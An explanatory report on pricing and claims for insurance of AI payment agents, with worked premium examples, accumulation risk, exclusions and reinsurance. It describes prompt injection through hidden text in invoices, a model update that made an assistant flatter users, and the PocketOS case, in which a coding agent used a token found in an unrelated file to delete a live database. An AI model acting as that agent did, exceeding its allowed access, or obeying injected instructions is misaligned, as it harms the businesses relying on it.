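The figures in this example are invented. The hotel group's agent makes 200,000 payments a year, and one in 10,000 is an uncaught error that costs $1,200 after any refund. There is also a 1% chance each year of a $1.5 million fraud. The underwriter sets the system factor at 1.2 because the agent's logs are poor. The sector factor is 1.0 and the accumulation loading is 1.25.

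| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200,000 × 1/10,000 × $1,200 | $24,000 |
| Fraud | 1% × $1.5 million | $15,000 |
| Expected loss | $24,000 + $15,000 | $39,000 |
| Adjusted loss | $39,000 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 1.25 | $58,500 |
| Premium | $58,500 ÷ (1 − 0.35) | $90,000 |

The 35% in the last step is for both expenses and profit. The published formula has only a profit margin there, but an insurer also has to cover commissions, testing, claims handling and taxes. If it allowed only for a 5% profit, it would charge about $61,600, leaving about $3,100 for those costs and its profit.

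The insurer divides $58,500 by 0.65 instead of adding 35% because expenses and profit are a share of the premium. Adding 35% would give a premium of about $79,000, leaving only 26% of it for expenses and profit.

With a deductible of $5,000 per loss, the policy no longer covers any of the $1,200 errors. The insurer then pays only for the fraud, which has a 1% chance each year of costing it $1,495,000, so its expected loss is $14,950 a year. After the same adjustments, the premium is $34,500.

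If the policy also has a $250,000 sublimit for fraud, the insurer's expected payment falls to $2,500 a year and the premium to about $5,769. The hotel group then bears $1.25 million of the fraud loss as well as the cost of all the errors. The last two columns of the table include the premium and assume exactly 20 errors.

| Policy | Premium | Expected losses the company bears | Total cost without fraud | Total cost with fraud |
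|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $39,000 | $24,000 | $1,524,000 |
| Full cover | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| $5,000 deductible | $34,500 | $24,050 | $58,500 | $63,500 |
| Deductible and $250,000 fraud sublimit | $5,769 | $36,500 | $29,769 | $1,279,769 |

The policy with only the deductible costs less than full cover even in a year with a fraud. With full cover, the hotel group would pay about $55,000 to insure $24,000 of fairly predictable errors, which it could pay for itself. In a year without fraud, full cover would be cheaper only if there were at least 47 errors.

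The cheapest policy pays for a sixth of the fraud and leaves the hotel group with almost 94% of its original expected loss. It is good value only if the group could survive losing $1.25 million.

These results depend on every error costing $1,200. Suppose one error a year costs $15,000 and the other 19 cost much less, so that the average is still $1,200. With the $5,000 deductible, the insurer would then pay $10,000 of the large loss, and the premium would rise by about $23,000. An underwriter therefore needs to know how much losses vary as well as their average.

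### The estimate that matters most is the weakest

The hotel group can learn its error rate fairly quickly from real payments. A test would have to be large, because even 30,000 payments without an error would show only that the rate is probably no worse than about 1 in 10,000. But with 200,000 payments a year, the company should have about 20 errors to study by the first renewal.

Nobody can check the 1% chance of fraud in the same way, because even if the true figure is 2%, the company will most likely go decades without a fraud. The deductible removes the losses that the insurer can estimate well, so the price depends almost entirely on this guess. At 2%, the premium should be $69,000 instead of $34,500.

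Xu and colleagues add a separate charge for rare, large losses:

Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer chooses θ, a general margin, and λ, the weight it gives to the worst cases. Because of λ, two policies with the same expected loss can have different premiums. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of a $250,000 claim each year, and another has a 50% chance of a $5,000 claim. Both have an expected loss of $2,500. In the worst 5% of years, the first policy costs an average of $50,000, because one in five of those years includes the claim. The second costs an average of $5,000. If λ is 0.3, it adds $15,000 to the first premium and $1,500 to the second.

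In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, this charge raised the insurer's solvency rate from 1.7% to 23.8% when λ was 0.3, and from 4.5% to 79.8% when λ was 1. The insurer counted as solvent if one period's premiums covered its claims and administration without other capital or reinsurance, which is a harsh test. Fewer customers bought the policy at the higher prices.

A $15,000 charge would be excessive for the hotel group's cheapest policy if the insurer had many similar customers whose frauds were unrelated. The insurer would receive a few claims in most years and pay them from the other customers' premiums. The charge is easier to justify if one cause could produce all the claims at once.

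### Discounts for safeguards

Other kinds of insurance give some idea of how much a safeguard might reduce the premium. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, according to Trout and colleagues. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security, including multi-factor authentication, software that detects intrusions on company devices, and reliable backups. When anaesthetists adopted safer practices, insurers cut their malpractice premiums by 15% to 25%. These discounts are for other risks, so they don't show how much any safeguard reduces losses from a payment agent.

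Suppose the hotel group starts phoning suppliers before its agent pays into a new or changed bank account. The agent makes 500 such payments a year and each call costs $10, so the group spends $5,000 a year on calls. If the calls stop four out of five frauds, the yearly chance of fraud falls from 1% to 0.2%.

| Change to the policy with only a deductible | Premium |
|---|---|
| No discount | $34,500 |
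| 25% discount, the most in the cyber examples | $25,875 |
| 40% discount, the most in the nuclear examples | $20,700 |
| Full credit for stopping four out of five frauds | $6,900 |

An insurer is unlikely to give full credit for the calls at first. It doesn't know whether they will stop four out of five frauds, or whether staff will still be making them in November. Some of its expenses, such as testing the agent, also stay the same. But even the 25% discount saves the hotel group $8,625, more than the calls cost.

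Checking all 200,000 payments at $10 each would cost $2 million a year to prevent an expected loss of $39,000. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend a check only when the expected saving in claims exceeds its cost. They applied this rule to records of 1,000 real tasks by coding agents and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. More accurate premiums alone didn't reduce those losses, because a premium determines who pays for a loss but doesn't prevent it. The losses were again estimates, and coding errors may be easier or harder to catch than payment errors.

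### One defect can produce a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer sells the hotel group's cheapest policy to 1,000 similar companies. Each company has a 1% chance per year of a fraud that costs the insurer $250,000. The insurer collects about $5.77 million in premiums and has $3.75 million left for claims after expenses and profit. It expects ten claims totaling $2.5 million.

If the frauds are independent, a very bad year isn't much worse than an average one. In all but about one year in 200, the insurer will have no more than 19 claims, costing $4.75 million. To pay 19 claims, it needs about $1 million from other sources.

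Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a defect in a model that all 1,000 agents use. An attacker might discover a prompt injection that works on them all. The chance of this is 0.5% a year, and the other half of the risk is still independent. The expected loss is still almost exactly $2.5 million, but if the attacker exploits the defect against every policyholder, the insurer owes $250 million.

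Insurers normally become safer as they sell more policies, because the average claim per policy gets more predictable. Xu and colleagues show why this stops working when there is a shared cause. If the cause has a yearly probability of q, then however many policies the insurer sells, the variance of the average claim never falls below about:

q × (1 − q) × (average claim when the shared failure happens − average claim when it doesn't)²

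The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average.

| Policies | Standard deviation per policy, independent claims | Standard deviation per policy, with the shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about $790 | about $17,500 |
| 100,000 | about $80 | about $17,500 |

A common measure of insurers' risk can miss the defect. UK and EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a year of losses so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years. If the defect had a 0.4% chance of occurring each year (once in 250 years), and independent frauds made up the remaining 0.6%, the insurer's 1-in-200-year total would be about $3.75 million. That is lower than the $4.75 million for fully independent frauds, even though this insurer could lose $250 million.

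The accumulation loading of 1.25 adds about $1,150 to each premium, or $1.15 million in total, which is less than 0.5% of such a loss. The insurer would need to set aside about $246 million of capital. If investors wanted a 6% annual return on that capital, the return alone would cost almost $15,000 per policy, more than twice the current premium. An insurer with many other kinds of business could set aside less for these policies, because the same capital would also support its other business. Leung and colleagues similarly argue that, for failures at model suppliers, a premium large enough to cover the greatest possible shared loss would be more than customers would pay.

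The $250 million is also a worst case. If the attacker reached only a tenth of the companies before the supplier fixed the defect, the claims would total $25 million. The insurer can't be sure of that fraction in advance.

### A few suppliers behind many agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses build into their own software. Trout and colleagues take this figure from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents depend on. Different agents can also share a payment platform or a software tool. For example, researchers found a flaw that could expose customer data in every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce.

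A model supplier can cause trouble without an attack. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A similar change in a payment agent might make it too willing to believe a vendor who insists that a bill is unpaid.

Most companies that build agents have a backup model from another supplier, according to Trout and colleagues. The backup works well in an outage, because the agent's software can detect that the first model isn't responding. It helps much less if the first model keeps responding but starts mistaking reminders for new invoices, because nothing triggers the switch.

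Failures can also have shared causes other than a common supplier. A court ruling could make many companies liable for their agents' mistakes at once, or a prompt injection could spread from one company's agent to another's. Trout and colleagues consider the accumulation risk low for now, or manageable with exclusions, but expect this to change quickly as more companies depend on the same models.

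Leung and colleagues explain why insurers can't simply treat a model failure like a hurricane. Insurers can estimate a hurricane's damage from its path and wind speed, but a faulty model update has no comparable measure of strength. It may affect only certain prompts, and customers may not notice for weeks. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't easily price a supplier's mistake that affects many companies.

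### Exclusions are easier to write than to prove

An insurer can avoid much of this risk by excluding failures at model suppliers, an approach that Trout and colleagues favour for now, though they call it blunt. The exclusion should also reduce the premium, so a buyer who is offered it at the same price has reason to ask why. In the example, the shared defect accounts for half the expected claims, so excluding it and changing nothing else should cut the premium from $5,769 to about $2,885. The premium should fall further if the insurer also lowers the accumulation loading, because most of the reason for that loading has gone.

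Proving that the exclusion applies can be hard. Suppose the hotel group's agent pays a fraudster because of a hidden instruction in an invoice. The model followed the instruction, but the agent's operator could have filtered it out and the hotel group could have blocked payments to new accounts, so all three contributed to the loss.

Trout and colleagues suggest giving the same prompt to the model without the operator's software around it. An investigator would also check the documents the agent had looked up, any extra training data and the operator's standing instructions, which may have put unsuitable pressure on the model. This requires detailed logs. The model may also answer differently the second time, or the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

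If the same trick works on the bare model in 90 out of 100 attempts, the insurer has good evidence of a weakness in the model. Three successes would be poor evidence, although the loss may have been one of those rare cases. Even 90 wouldn't settle the claim if the policy excludes only "failures" of the model, because every current model may be somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection.

The exclusion may be easiest to enforce when many claims arrive at once, which is also when the insurer needs it most. If 400 companies with different operators but the same model report the same mistake in the same week, that suggests the supplier caused it. But investigating a single claim could cost more than the $250,000 at stake.

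### Limits on losses with one cause

An insurer can also limit coverage for shared losses rather than exclude them. Suppose each of the 1,000 companies would otherwise claim $250,000 because of the same defect.

| Measure | Most the insurer pays for the defect | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | Each receives $250,000 |
| No more than 200 policies for users of any one model | $50 million | The insurer turns some applicants away |
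| A $25,000 sublimit for failures at a model supplier | $25 million | Each receives $25,000 |
| An exclusion for failures at a model supplier | Nothing, if the insurer can prove the cause | Each receives nothing |

For the second measure, the insurer must know which model each policyholder uses and learn when it changes. Zhu would set limits for shared cloud services and software connections as well as models. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to introduce special sublimits and exclusions for supplier failures well before any government scheme appears.

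An aggregate limit is the most a policy pays for all claims in a year. Zhu recommends a separate one for AI losses, as in Vanguard AI. If the hotel group had a $1 million aggregate limit and its agent caused five losses of $250,000 each in one year, the insurer would pay for four. But an aggregate limit on each policy does not protect the insurer when one defect leads to a single claim from each of 1,000 customers.

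The policy also has to define when several mistakes count as one loss. Suppose all 20 of the hotel group's errors happen because its agent misreads the same invoice layout. If they count as separate losses of $1,200, each falls below the $5,000 deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss of $24,000, the insurer pays $19,000. If this happened every year, the premium with the $5,000 deductible should be about $78,000 instead of $34,500.

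Such definitions have led to enormous disputes. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies specify what connects a series of errors, for instance whether similar mistakes from one faulty dataset count as a single loss. Insurers and policyholders should test the wording on small and large errors, because combining losses means the hotel group bears only one deductible but could also restrict its payout to the limit for a single loss.

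### What reinsurance can absorb

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. Zhu considers aggregate excess-of-loss reinsurance a practical addition to quota shares when insuring AI agents.

With a 60% quota share, the reinsurer would pay $150 million of the $250 million and the insurer would pay the other $100 million. The insurer would also pass 60% of its premiums to the reinsurer, which would usually pay a commission towards the insurer's expenses.

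Aggregate excess-of-loss reinsurance pays when an insurer's total claims for the year pass an agreed amount. Suppose the insurer buys $45 million of cover for total claims above $5 million. In a bad year with 19 independent frauds, the reinsurer pays nothing because claims total $4.75 million. In the year of the shared defect, the reinsurer pays the full $45 million and the insurer pays the remaining $205 million.

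The insurer would need $245 million of reinsurance to cover the whole loss above $5 million. With a 0.5% chance of paying that amount, the reinsurer would expect to lose about $1.2 million a year. That is about a fifth of the insurer's premium income, before the reinsurer adds anything for its costs and risk.

Reinsurance transfers the shared risk but doesn't remove it. If ten insurers have the same portfolio and each passes 60% of its losses to the same reinsurer, a defect that affects every customer costs the reinsurer $1.5 billion. The reinsurer may therefore impose the same exclusions on the insurers that they impose on their customers. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covered losses from one AI failure across several insurers.

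Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest but let the insurer keep their money if a defined disaster happens. Nobody has agreed on how to define such a disaster for AI. Leung and colleagues point out that an outage at a model supplier may not match insurers' losses. For example, a bond triggered by a 12-hour outage would pay the insurer nothing if the model stayed online but sent money to the wrong accounts.

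## Settle a claim and record what caused it

On Tuesday, the kitchen wholesaler's agent pays a $40,000 invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier. On Wednesday, the real supplier phones to ask for payment, and the bookkeeper finds that the money went to an account nobody recognises.

The bookkeeper has to stop the agent without destroying evidence. The safest way is to ask the bank to block the agent's access, because that works even if the agent's own stop button fails. Resetting or deleting the agent could erase its settings and its record of its actions. Someone should also cancel any payments it has scheduled, since the same fraudster may have sent more than one invoice.

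In the same phone call, the bookkeeper should ask the bank to recall the money. A bank usually can't cancel a completed transfer unless the receiving bank agrees, and the receiving bank can return only what is still in the account. The wholesaler should also report the fraud to the FBI's complaint centre, which can ask banks to freeze stolen funds. Coalition says the first 48 hours often determine how much money comes back, and about 30 have already passed.

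The wholesaler should then notify its cyber insurer and its crime insurer, since either might owe something. It should also write to the agent's operator, so that the operator can tell its own errors and omissions insurer. Crime policies commonly require a sworn statement of the loss within a set time, often 120 days. Cyber policies may not pay for investigators whom the policyholder hired without asking the insurer first.

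Even if the wholesaler notifies two insurers, both may reject the claim. Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders, imagines a lawyer who cites court decisions that a chatbot invented. In this example, one insurer rejects the claim as a professional error, and the other rejects it as a cyber claim. The wholesaler should ask each insurer for its reasons in writing, since two such refusals may contradict each other.

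Cyber insurers often run a 24-hour hotline and have lawyers and investigators on call. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to add specialists who can diagnose a misbehaving agent, isolate it and return it to a safe state. They say this kind of service is still at an early stage.

### Four explanations for the same payment

A fraudster sent the invoice, but that doesn't explain why the agent paid it. Different records would support each explanation:

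| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Model error | The invoice has no hidden text. The settings required the agent to compare account numbers, and its log records a match although the numbers differ. |
| Configuration error | The settings history shows that someone switched off the check on new account numbers in March. The agent followed the settings that remained. |
| Prompt injection | The original file contains hidden instructions, and the log shows that the agent changed its plan just after reading them. |
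| Valid instruction | The approval record shows that the bookkeeper, fooled by an email, entered the new account number and told the agent to pay. |

The last explanation is the easiest to fit into an existing crime policy, because the fraudster deceived an employee.

Some of this evidence is easy to lose. If the bookkeeper prints the invoice and deletes the email, any white text on a white background is lost. If the agent picked up its instructions from a website, the page may have changed by the time anyone looks, and Trout and colleagues note that the policyholder doesn't control that page. The operator may also delete its logs after a few weeks, so the wholesaler should ask the operator in writing to keep them.

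More than one explanation can be true. Suppose an investigator finds both hidden text in the invoice and a disabled check, then rebuilds the agent with a test bank account and runs it 100 times in each of four conditions. These results are invented:

| | Check off | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with hidden text | 88 payments to the fraudster | 0 |
| Same invoice without hidden text | 31 payments to the fraudster | 0 |

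The hidden text made the payment much more likely, but the fraud would have failed if the account details check had been on. An insurer could reasonably pay if its policy covers manipulation, or refuse if its policy excludes a failure to verify account details. The policy has to specify what happens when a covered cause and an excluded cause combine, because further testing won't settle that.

The investigator would also compare these findings with the wholesaler's application. If the wholesaler told the insurer in January that staff phone every supplier whose bank details change, and someone switched that check off in March, the insurer will want to know who decided that and why. Trout and colleagues recommend investigating such decisions as well as the software, and checking whether anyone ignored a warning from earlier tests. They would record three kinds of cause: the way the system was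 built, the circumstances it encountered, and the agent's own errors in observing, reasoning or acting.

They also concede that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. At $400 an hour, 60 hours of work would cost $24,000, more than half the wholesaler's loss. For a claim this size, the insurer will probably rely on the invoice, the settings history and the agent's log.

### Who pays for what remains

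Suppose the bank recovers $12,000, leaving a loss of $28,000. The wholesaler's cyber policy has a $100,000 sublimit for this kind of fraud and a $10,000 deductible. Its crime policy has a $300,000 limit and a $5,000 deductible. The two policies have no agreed rule for dividing a loss, unlike the pair in Vanguard AI.

If both insurers accept the claim and share it in proportion to those maximums, the cyber insurer's share is $7,000 and the crime insurer's is $21,000. Each might then subtract its own deductible, in which case the cyber insurer would pay nothing and the crime insurer would pay $16,000. The crime policy alone would have paid $23,000, so the wholesaler would be $7,000 worse off for having two policies. It should object to bearing two deductibles for one loss.

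The insurer that pays can try to recover money from the operator, whose contract caps its liability at $6,000. Under many crime policies, such recoveries go to the insurer before they go toward the policyholder's deductible, so the wholesaler may receive none of the $6,000. It still has to protect the insurer's right to claim against the operator. If the operator offers a $1,000 credit in return for a promise not to sue, the wholesaler should ask its insurers before signing, because it could lose its cover by making that promise.

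### PocketOS, a loss with no attacker

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's live database, though nobody had attacked the company or deceived the agent. The agent sent no money, so this was not a payment loss, but the case is still useful to insurers because the people involved described it publicly in unusual detail.

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came across mismatched login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it found in an unrelated file to send a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. The volume turned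 out to hold the live database, and the backups appeared to have been deleted with it.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also had disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. The widely quoted figure of 30 hours of disruption comes from Crane's first post, which appeared before the data came back on Sunday, so PocketOS went without its recent data for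 closer to two days.

Another business might not get its data back. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a command run inside the database asked for the same help. Someone replied that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards were for deletions of a whole volume.

Crane created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway didn't warn that it could also delete data. Crane also says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Users who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since extended this to deletions made through the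 route the agent used.

Crane also published the agent's list of the safety rules it had broken, which the headline calls a confession. An insurer should give this list little weight, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question from Crane. The command, the token and the time of the deletion are much better evidence.

PocketOS doesn't seem to have said what insurance it had. If it had the usual policies, they might have responded as follows:

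- A cyber policy that requires an intruder probably wouldn't pay, as Infosecurity Magazine points out, because the agent used valid credentials. But many cyber policies also cover accidental outages. Such a policy might have paid for lost income and for the work of rebuilding bookings, after a waiting period of perhaps 12 hours.
- A technology errors and omissions policy would be the natural place for claims by the rental companies, since PocketOS's service had failed them.
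- General liability and crime policies probably wouldn't help, because PocketOS lost only data and nobody stole anything.

PocketOS or its insurer might also have had a claim against Railway or Cursor, subject to the liability caps in their contracts. Those two companies could have blamed each other, or blamed PocketOS for leaving the token in a file. Crane contacted a lawyer, but a web search found no report of an insurance claim, payout or lawsuit.

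CyberCube, a firm that models insurers' risks, says AI can cause harm without a malicious actor even when it works as designed, for example when a chatbot gives a misleading answer. PocketOS's agent, however, broke its rules, so a policy that covers an agent exceeding its authority would fit this loss better than one that covers only intruders.

### Few claims and many lawsuits

To calculate how often AI agents cause insured payment losses, an insurer needs the number of claims paid and the number of policies that covered such agents. Neither figure is public. A general web search found no report of an insurer paying for money that an agent sent by mistake. This is only weak evidence that no insurer has done so, because the search didn't include court records, news archives or insurers' own claims reports, and insurers rarely publicise individual payments.

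In a Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals reported AI-linked losses among their policyholders. That figure doesn't show what share of policies had losses, because the survey counts professionals. A broker with one affected client out of 500 counts the same as one with 50 affected clients, and a broker and an insurer may both report the same loss.

Lawsuits are easier to count, but the totals depend on the definition. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024. For their own analysis, they used a George Washington University database that had 411 entries after they removed duplicates. Of these, 217 involved generative AI, language models or similar technology, and 173 of those dated from 2023 to 2025, less than a quarter of the number cited for 2025 alone.

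Neither count separates AI agents that handle money from other AI, and many of the suits don't involve such agents. In one of the largest known claims, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries published false statements about the company, according to Insurance Business. That case might be very useful to an insurer that covers publishers, but it is almost no help in estimating how often an agent will pay the wrong invoice.

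Lawsuits also omit disputes that the parties settle before anyone files suit. A wholesaler that loses $4,000 to a duplicate payment is more likely to argue with the operator's support desk than to sue.

### An index of incidents and usage

Trout and colleagues had no count of claims, so they tried to measure whether AI is going wrong less often per unit of usage, much as road safety is measured in deaths per mile driven. They combined several public measures of incidents into one index and several measures of usage into another, setting each measure to 1 in 2023 where data existed for that year.

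| | Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|---|
| What it combines | Reports in the public AI Incident Database; OpenAI's content moderation and child-safety reports; Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports; lawsuits | Monthly users of Gemini; weekly users of ChatGPT; daily ChatGPT messages; text processed by AI models; business spending on models, counted twice |
| Level in 2025 | 3.77 | 19.26 |

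Dividing 3.77 by 19.26 gives 0.196, a fall of about 80% in incidents per unit of usage. The researchers then repeated the calculation, leaving out one or two of the measures at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. When they removed a single measure, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of the 2023 level. The ratio rose only in the version that left out both public incident reports and lawsuits, which relied on company disclosures with very little data for 2023.

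These checks show that the fall doesn't depend on one source. They can't show that the sources measure the right thing, and Trout and colleagues call the incident index the weaker of the two. Its biases pull in different directions:

- As AI becomes routine, journalists may report fewer of its failures. The researchers suspect that this outweighs the effect of growing public interest, which would make the fall look larger than it is.
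- Companies that look harder for misuse find more of it, and their figures include harm they prevented. This would make the fall look smaller than it is.
- Lawsuits depend on lawyers' interest and on legal theories as well as on harm.

The usage index mostly covers consumers, although the researchers are mainly interested in businesses. To compensate, they counted business spending twice, which they call an ad hoc correction. They also have only three annual figures, some incomplete, and can't observe failures that companies don't disclose.

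Only one comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by about an eighth, far less than one might expect from the main result. Better detection could explain part of the difference.

The index is even less informative about payments. Bans on abusive accounts and reports of child abuse material raise it, but a duplicate invoice that a company writes off without reporting doesn't. It also doesn't measure the size of losses. If incidents became 80% less frequent per unit of usage but five times as expensive, an insurer's expected loss per unit would stay the same.

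### The 92% of incidents that cyber controls didn't help

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. Kenneally found that no standard cyber control would plausibly have stopped or materially reduced the harm in 329 of them (92%). Such controls would have partly helped in the other 28, but would not have fully prevented any of the incidents.

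These controls, which a company puts in place before a breach, include multi-factor authentication, software updates and tools that detect malicious activity. Kenneally argues that none of them can establish whether an AI's authorised decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority". This is clearly true of the wholesaler's duplicate payment, where the agent had permission to pay.

The 92% figure covers only standard cyber controls. A daily limit at the bank, a rule against duplicate invoices or a phone call to the supplier isn't one of these, but any of them could prevent a bad payment. The figure also depends on which controls count as standard. PocketOS's loss, which came just after the sample ended, shows why. Security teams have long advised giving each login only the access it needs, and a narrower token would have prevented the deletion. The loss would count as preventable if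 the list of standard controls included this advice, but it might not under a shorter list.

Insurers also can't apply the 92% to claims when setting a price, because it is a share of publicised incidents. Public incident databases include many harms that a payment policy wouldn't cover, such as invented legal citations and discriminatory decisions, and few of the small financial errors that an insurer would expect to pay for most often.

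Kenneally has a commercial interest in the answer. She is chief executive of DLTASKOP, a company that aims to supply underwriters with the evidence to price AI risk, and such evidence is worth more if existing cyber assessments don't work. Before she began this count, she had also argued in *Artificial Insurance* that conventional insurance was misaligned with AI risk, after examining 15 categories of it. None of this makes the count wrong, but it could have influenced her coding, because coding an incident requires judgement. Someone with no stake in the result could code the same 357 incidents and see how often their coding matches hers.

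### How AI disappears from claims records

An insurer may pay for an AI agent's mistake without recording that AI was involved. Claims staff usually record the type of policy and a general cause, and an agent's mistake often fits an existing category.

| Loss | Likely entry | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| An agent follows hidden text and pays a fraudster | Transfer fraud | The fraudster deceived software, not an employee |
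| A bookkeeping firm's agent uses outdated tax rates and a client sues | Professional negligence | An agent did the calculation |
| A coding agent deletes a live database | System outage | Nobody attacked and no equipment failed |
| An agent pays a $4,000 invoice twice, below the deductible | None | The whole loss |

These entries are correct, and they may be all the insurer needs to settle the claim. As with deepfakes, a claims handler has little reason to investigate further if the payout would be the same. Sometimes the policyholder doesn't know what caused the loss either. Trout and colleagues note that an agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results without any sign of trouble, whereas ordinary software often crashes.

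Poor records can also create false trends. Suppose AI agents contribute to 60 of an insurer's claims in one year, but staff mention AI in only 12 of them. The insurer then adds a compulsory question about AI to its claims form. The next year, agents contribute to 55 claims and staff identify 50 of them. Recorded AI claims more than quadruple, although the actual number falls.

Incident databases have a different weakness. They can keep an early account of an event after it has been corrected elsewhere. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary written by AI, lists "significant data loss". Railway recovered the data, so an underwriter who relied on this summary would overestimate the damage. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the date and names the agent, the model and the host, but an insurer also needs the cost of the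 incident to set a price, and PocketOS doesn't appear to have published it.

### Common codes and shared databases

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database that combines public reports with their own claims. Each entry would describe the AI system and its model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the causes and any technical evidence. They list preliminary fields and leave the full template to a later paper. They suggest that ACORD, which sets data standards for insurers, and the Lloyd's Market Association write standard claims forms.

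The simplest design would keep the existing codes and add a few fields. The wholesaler's claim would still be coded "transfer fraud", so insurers could compare it with earlier frauds, but the new fields would record that an agent made the payment, that prompt injection contributed and that someone had switched off a check. The fields have to allow "unknown" as an answer, or busy staff will enter "no AI" whenever they can't tell.

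Adding fields to a form improves the data only if people fill them in. Reviewers of the proposal warned that AI is used in so many industries that a detailed form could become a burden, especially for businesses that merely use an agent. Trout and colleagues therefore favour general categories of failure and would leave industry-specific details to existing reporting systems.

Insurers have shared data before. Several large cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView in 2021 to analyse their combined claims. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential system for reporting safety problems, including near misses. US law also lets insurers pool claims data without breaking antitrust rules. According to Trout and colleagues, the main obstacle to sharing is competition, because an insurer with unusual data about a new risk hopes to price it better than its rivals. They argue that this advantage won't last with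 AI because the data go out of date within months.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make it harder to record what caused a loss. A company that expects to be sued may have its lawyers control the investigation so that the findings stay confidential and nobody can use them to prove negligence. Trout and colleagues report evidence of this in cyber insurance. They want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim, but a policyholder may resist if the report could help a customer sue.

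For these reasons they doubt that voluntary sharing will be enough, and they want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already includes reporting requirements for serious incidents with high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to regulators, and an agent that pays a kitchen wholesaler's bills probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

An underwriter couldn't calculate how often claims occur from a shared list of claims alone, because 40 mistaken payments could come from 400 insured businesses or 400,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that US insurance regulators and Lloyd's collect the number of AI policies in force, the premiums and the loss ratios (claims and related costs divided by premiums). For payment agents, the number and value of the payments they make would also be useful. Insurers also need the data quickly, because claims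 can take a year or more to affect prices, and by then many policyholders will be using a different model.

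## Interpret what prices, limits and exclusions say about risk

Insurers have published almost no claims data on AI agents, so people try to infer the risk from what insurers charge and what they refuse to cover. A premium depends on how likely the insurer thinks a loss is, but also on several other factors, and an outsider usually can't separate their effects.

### Working backwards from a premium

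The hotel group's cheapest policy costs $5,769 a year and pays at most $250,000 for a fraud. The premium is 2.3% of the limit, a ratio reinsurers call the rate on line. The insurer has 65% of the premium available for losses, which is 1.5% of the limit, so it seems to expect a 1.5% chance of fraud each year.

The underwriter actually assumed 1%. The difference comes from two adjustments, 1.2 for the agent's poor logs and 1.25 for accumulation risk, which multiply to 1.5. If poor logs really do make fraud more likely, the insurer's estimate for this customer is closer to 1.2%. The accumulation loading covers the chance that hundreds of other customers have a fraud in the same week, and doesn't mean that one at the hotel group is any more likely.

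An outsider would also have to guess the 65%. Guesses of 50% and 80% give probabilities of about 1.2% and 1.8%, so the error is fairly small. Assuming every claim uses the whole limit can cause a much larger error. That assumption is correct for the hotel group only because the hypothetical fraud always costs $1.5 million. With the same adjustments, a 10% chance of a $25,000 claim would cost the same to insure as a 1% chance of a $250,000 claim.

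### Six reasons for a high price

Suppose a second insurer quotes $11,538 for similar cover, twice as much. Any one of these could explain the whole difference:

| Reason | What would double the price |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | The insurer thinks the chance of fraud is 2%. |
| Uncertainty | It thinks 1% is the most likely figure but sees a one-in-ten chance that the truth is 11%, so its average is 2%. |
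| Cost of capital | It sets aside an extra $96 million in case its 1,000 customers all have the same failure, and investors want 6% a year on that money. |
| Legal defence | It also covers lawsuits, and expects a 5% chance of one that costs $50,000 to defend, even if the customer wins. |
| Adverse selection | It can't identify the careless buyers, and expects half its customers to have a 3% chance of fraud. |
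| Little competition | No other insurer will cover this agent, so it can charge more. |

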